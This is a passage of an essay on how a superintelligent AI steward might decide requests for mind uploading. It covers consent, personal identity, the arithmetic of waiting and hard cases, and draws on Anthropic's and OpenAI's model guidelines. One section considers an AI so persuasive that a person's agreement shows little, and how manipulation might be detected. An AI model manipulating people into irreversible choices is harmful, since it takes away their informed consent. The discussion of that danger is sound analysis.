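Finally, the steward could leave the decision to legislatures, courts and medical bodies and follow the rules they set. Voters can read and change those rules, but they can't audit a superintelligence's judgement. The drawbacks are that legislators may take ten years to permit something while people die, and that a bad government will write bad rules.

The policies work better together. Law should settle who may ask and what safeguards apply. Within the law, the steward should first offer whatever leaves the most choices open. Concern for someone's welfare justifies warning them, offering treatment or suggesting they wait, but never uploading them if they haven't asked. If a competent adult has heard the warnings and alternatives and still wants to go ahead, and the request concerns only them, the decision should be theirs.

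### What AI companies tell their models

Today's rules for AI models show how companies balance autonomy against paternalism, though they weren't written with uploading in mind and govern models far weaker than a steward. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. If someone decides to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. Anthropic wants Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and doesn't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

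These passages favour granting informed requests, but others favour caution. The model is meant to respect choices within a person's own purview, which may not include creating another conscious being. Anthropic also generally treats harm that the model causes directly as worse than harm it makes easier for someone else, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar. A steward that takes a brain apart would cause any harm directly. Under the constitution, the model should also consider whether a harm is reversible, whether the person consented, and how vulnerable they are. It should raise concerns before starting a task, as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop partway, and this applies literally to a scan that destroys the brain.

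OpenAI relies more on instructions. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* tells models to follow a defined chain of command when goals such as helping users and preventing serious harm conflict. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. An AI built on this principle would refuse an upload that the rules forbade, even if it thought the upload would do the person good.

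Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that Anthropic's usage policy also requires that a qualified person be able to review Claude's health recommendations, and that the person they concern know AI was involved. A human reviewer could not check a superintelligence's neuroscience, but could check that the person asking to be uploaded understood the offer and that nobody had pressed them to accept it.

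### Consent when experts disagree about survival

In medicine, informed consent requires that a patient is able to decide, has heard the risks and alternatives, understands them, and chooses freely. A surgeon can tell patients that one in fifty dies during an operation because people agree on which patients died. After an upload, two experts could talk to the resulting person and still disagree about whether the patient had survived.

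Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person as the original, and so do the people most likely to depend on the technology. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of people interested in cryonics in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

An aligned AI could give a single number, such as a 30% chance of survival, but that number would depend on the AI's own view of personal identity. It would be more honest to give the chance that the upload would function as the brain did, then set out the arguments for and against its being conscious and being the same person. The person would judge how likely those two things are. To check that the person understood, the AI could ask them to explain why a copy made while the original is alive is a problem for the view that people survive uploading, and what they would lose if that view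 were wrong.

Requiring people to accept certain death would be too strict, since nobody asks that of a heart patient who accepts a 10% risk of it. Assisted dying is a more useful comparison, because laws such as Oregon's let some terminally ill adults choose certain death. If uploading turned out to kill one of them, they would have lost only what the law already let them give up. A healthy 30-year-old has no such option and far more to lose, so a steward should demand much stronger evidence of a settled wish.

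If the person asks the steward whether they would survive uploading, it should answer. Anthropic wants its models to share information people would want, but to be wary of promoting their own views. A steward could respect both aims by first asking for the person's opinion, then giving its own answer with reasons, and then arranging for someone who disagrees to reply.

### Whether to wait

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 60% today and will be 90% in ten years. A healthy 30-year-old with a 1% risk of dying in the meantime does better to wait:

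0.99 × 90% ≈ 89%, against 60% now.

They also get to live those ten years. Waiting is the better choice if their chance of surviving the wait is above 60/90, or two in three. Doubts about consciousness and identity don't change this comparison if waiting would not resolve them, because they reduce both figures by the same proportion. But these doubts matter a great deal to whether the person should upload at all.

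The best wait may be longer or shorter than ten years, depending on a person's risk of dying. Bostrom's timing formula gives the wait with the best chance of a good outcome, assuming that the chance of failure keeps shrinking at the same rate and that the death rate after uploading is zero. For someone whose risk of dying is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 29 years. At 2% a year it is just over eight years, and above about 9% it is zero.

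A patient with six months to live is far above that threshold. But uploading begins with fixing the brain, and the patient could have that done now and leave the scan until later. If *s* is the chance that the stored brain stays usable and that somebody eventually uploads it, storage is better when *s* × 90% is more than 60%, which again means *s* above two in three. This assumes that the improvement comes from better scanning and modelling, because better fixation would come too late for a brain already in storage.

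### Hard requests

The policies give different answers to the requests below.

| Request | Any informed request | Welfare only | Undoable steps only | Human rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person in despair | Grant it if they are competent | Treat the despair first | Refuse | Probably a waiting period |
| A child | Refuse until adulthood | Perhaps grant it if the child is dying | Refuse | Parents and courts decide |
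| Someone with dementia who asked years earlier | Grant it if the old request still counts | Depends on whose welfare counts | Refuse | Follow the law on advance instructions |
| Someone who wants many copies | Grant it | Ignores the cost to others | Refuse | Probably a limit |
| Someone whom the steward persuaded | Grant it | Grant it if the advice was good | Refuse | Require independent advice |

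A faithful upload of a person in despair would wake up in despair. If the person hopes the steward would remove the despair during the upload, the steward can offer to treat their living brain instead. The steward would also be wrong to refuse and end the conversation. Anthropic lets some Claude models end conversations with abusive users, but Clubic notes that this doesn't apply when the user shows signs of crisis and might hurt themselves or somebody else.

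*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists rules from the February 2025 version that models should not encourage self-harm, should try to prevent imminent harm, and should support users who discuss their mental health. Whether a rule on self-harm covers uploading depends on the disputed question of whether uploading is death, because if it is, helping a desperate person upload means helping them die.

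Anthropic suggests that its models imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Suppose 1,000 healthy people ask to be uploaded, ten of them are in a despair that will lift within three months, and the AI can't tell which ten. If it makes everyone wait three months, the other 990 each run about a 0.025% risk of dying in that time, or about a quarter of one expected death in total. The delay keeps the ten from taking an irreversible step. If all 1,000 had only a few months to live and 30% died during the delay, almost 300 people with a settled wish to be uploaded would miss their chance, unless someone preserved their brains.

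A healthy child loses almost nothing by waiting to decide as an adult. Unlike an adult's upload, a child's would also have to reproduce how the brain and its hormones change through adolescence, and an error there could leave someone unable to grow up. Parents already make medical decisions for dying children. If preservation worked, it would be a better choice for these children than uploading, since they could not understand the arguments about whether they would survive being uploaded. Somebody else would still have to decide later whether to upload them.

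**Someone with dementia who asked years earlier.** This person's brain deteriorates while they wait. If the disease cut their chance of a good outcome by 15% a year while the method's success rate rose from 60% to 90% over ten years, waiting those ten years would leave them about an 18% chance. The steward would give them the best chance by acting on their request soon after the diagnosis, but they might still be enjoying life then. A treatment that stopped the disease would remove the dilemma, so the steward should look for one first.

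If no treatment exists, the earlier request should count, especially if it specified when to act. But if the person now pulls away or says no, the steward should stop. The person may not remember why they made the request, but they would be the one undergoing the procedure, and they may not survive it. Someone who fears this outcome can make it less likely by choosing an early date while still competent.

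**Someone who wants many copies.** A request for 1,000 copies affects many other people. On present hardware, the copies would use about half of the world's AI processors, and if each copy could vote, one person would gain 1,000 votes. Anthropic tells its models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and a steward could reasonably apply that rule to a large enough set of copies.

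The person might offer to have the copies deleted after a week's work. McKenzie and colleagues say supporters of emulation disagree about whether this would be killing. Some hold that each copy immediately becomes a separate person, whose deletion is a death. Others think people consist mainly of their memories, so deleting a copy may be acceptable as long as the memories survive. Someone who holds the second view can sincerely agree to the plan and then change their mind as a copy on the seventh day. The steward should not delete copies against their wishes, so it should refuse to make any that it lacks the resources to keep running.

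An aligned AI can advise people about uploading without manipulating them, and a person can be glad to have been told about the option. But if the AI could persuade almost anyone, a person's agreement is little evidence that uploading suits them. Suppose uploading would suit half of the people it advises. If it persuades 95% of those whom uploading would suit and 90% of the rest, agreement raises the chance that uploading suits a person from 50% to only 51%. If it instead persuaded 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, agreement would raise that chance to 80%.

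Anthropic suggests checking for manipulation by asking whether the model would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out. This test can detect tricks but not an honest case that is too persuasive, so the steward should send the person to an independent adviser and ask again after a delay. It should also be slow to raise uploading with healthy people, since Anthropic holds a model's unprompted actions to a higher standard than requested ones. But it should mention the option to dying people, because otherwise it would be making the choice for them.

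### What the steward owes the upload

An upload will remember asking to be uploaded. That memory counts as consent if the upload is the same person as the original, but a new person would only have inherited someone else's memory of agreeing. Children don't consent to being born either, and their parents owe them a decent start in life because of that. An aligned AI that isn't sure whether the upload is the same person should allow for both possibilities by following the original's instructions where the upload still agrees with them, and by giving the upload what it would owe to someone it had brought into the world.

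The obligation begins before the upload wakes, because some uploads will go wrong. If engineering faults explain all the failures in the earlier example, uploading 1,000 people today would produce 400 faulty uploads, compared with 100 in ten years, and some of them might be confused or in pain. The person being uploaded can accept that risk for themselves, but not easily for a being who may be somebody else. This strengthens the case for waiting and counts against uploading a dying patient now if storage is nearly as good.

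Before starting an upload, the steward should secure the computing the upload needs. Once the upload is awake, the steward should tell it what it is and let it disagree with the original. An upload has a much stronger claim to moral status than current AI systems because it works the way a human brain does, and companies already take small precautions for those systems. According to Clubic, Anthropic's usage policy will prohibit prolonged and pointless cruelty towards its models from 12 November 2026, although the company calls their moral status deeply uncertain.

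If the original survives, the steward also has to settle how to divide the property. Chalmers admits that if Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, it becomes uncomfortable to give BioDave more rights than DigiDave. The two would have agreed about everything at the moment of copying, so the fairest time to divide the property is before the copying, when Dave doesn't know which of them he will wake up as.

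The steward should also ask the upload, soon after it wakes and again later, whether it wants to continue. The upload's answer is the best evidence of what it wants, even though its word proves little about whether it is the original. If it says no, the steward should check whether a fault is causing its distress and, if so, offer to repair it. Repair would alter a person who may prefer to stop, so it needs the upload's agreement. The steward can use the original's instructions as a guide only when the upload is too confused to answer.
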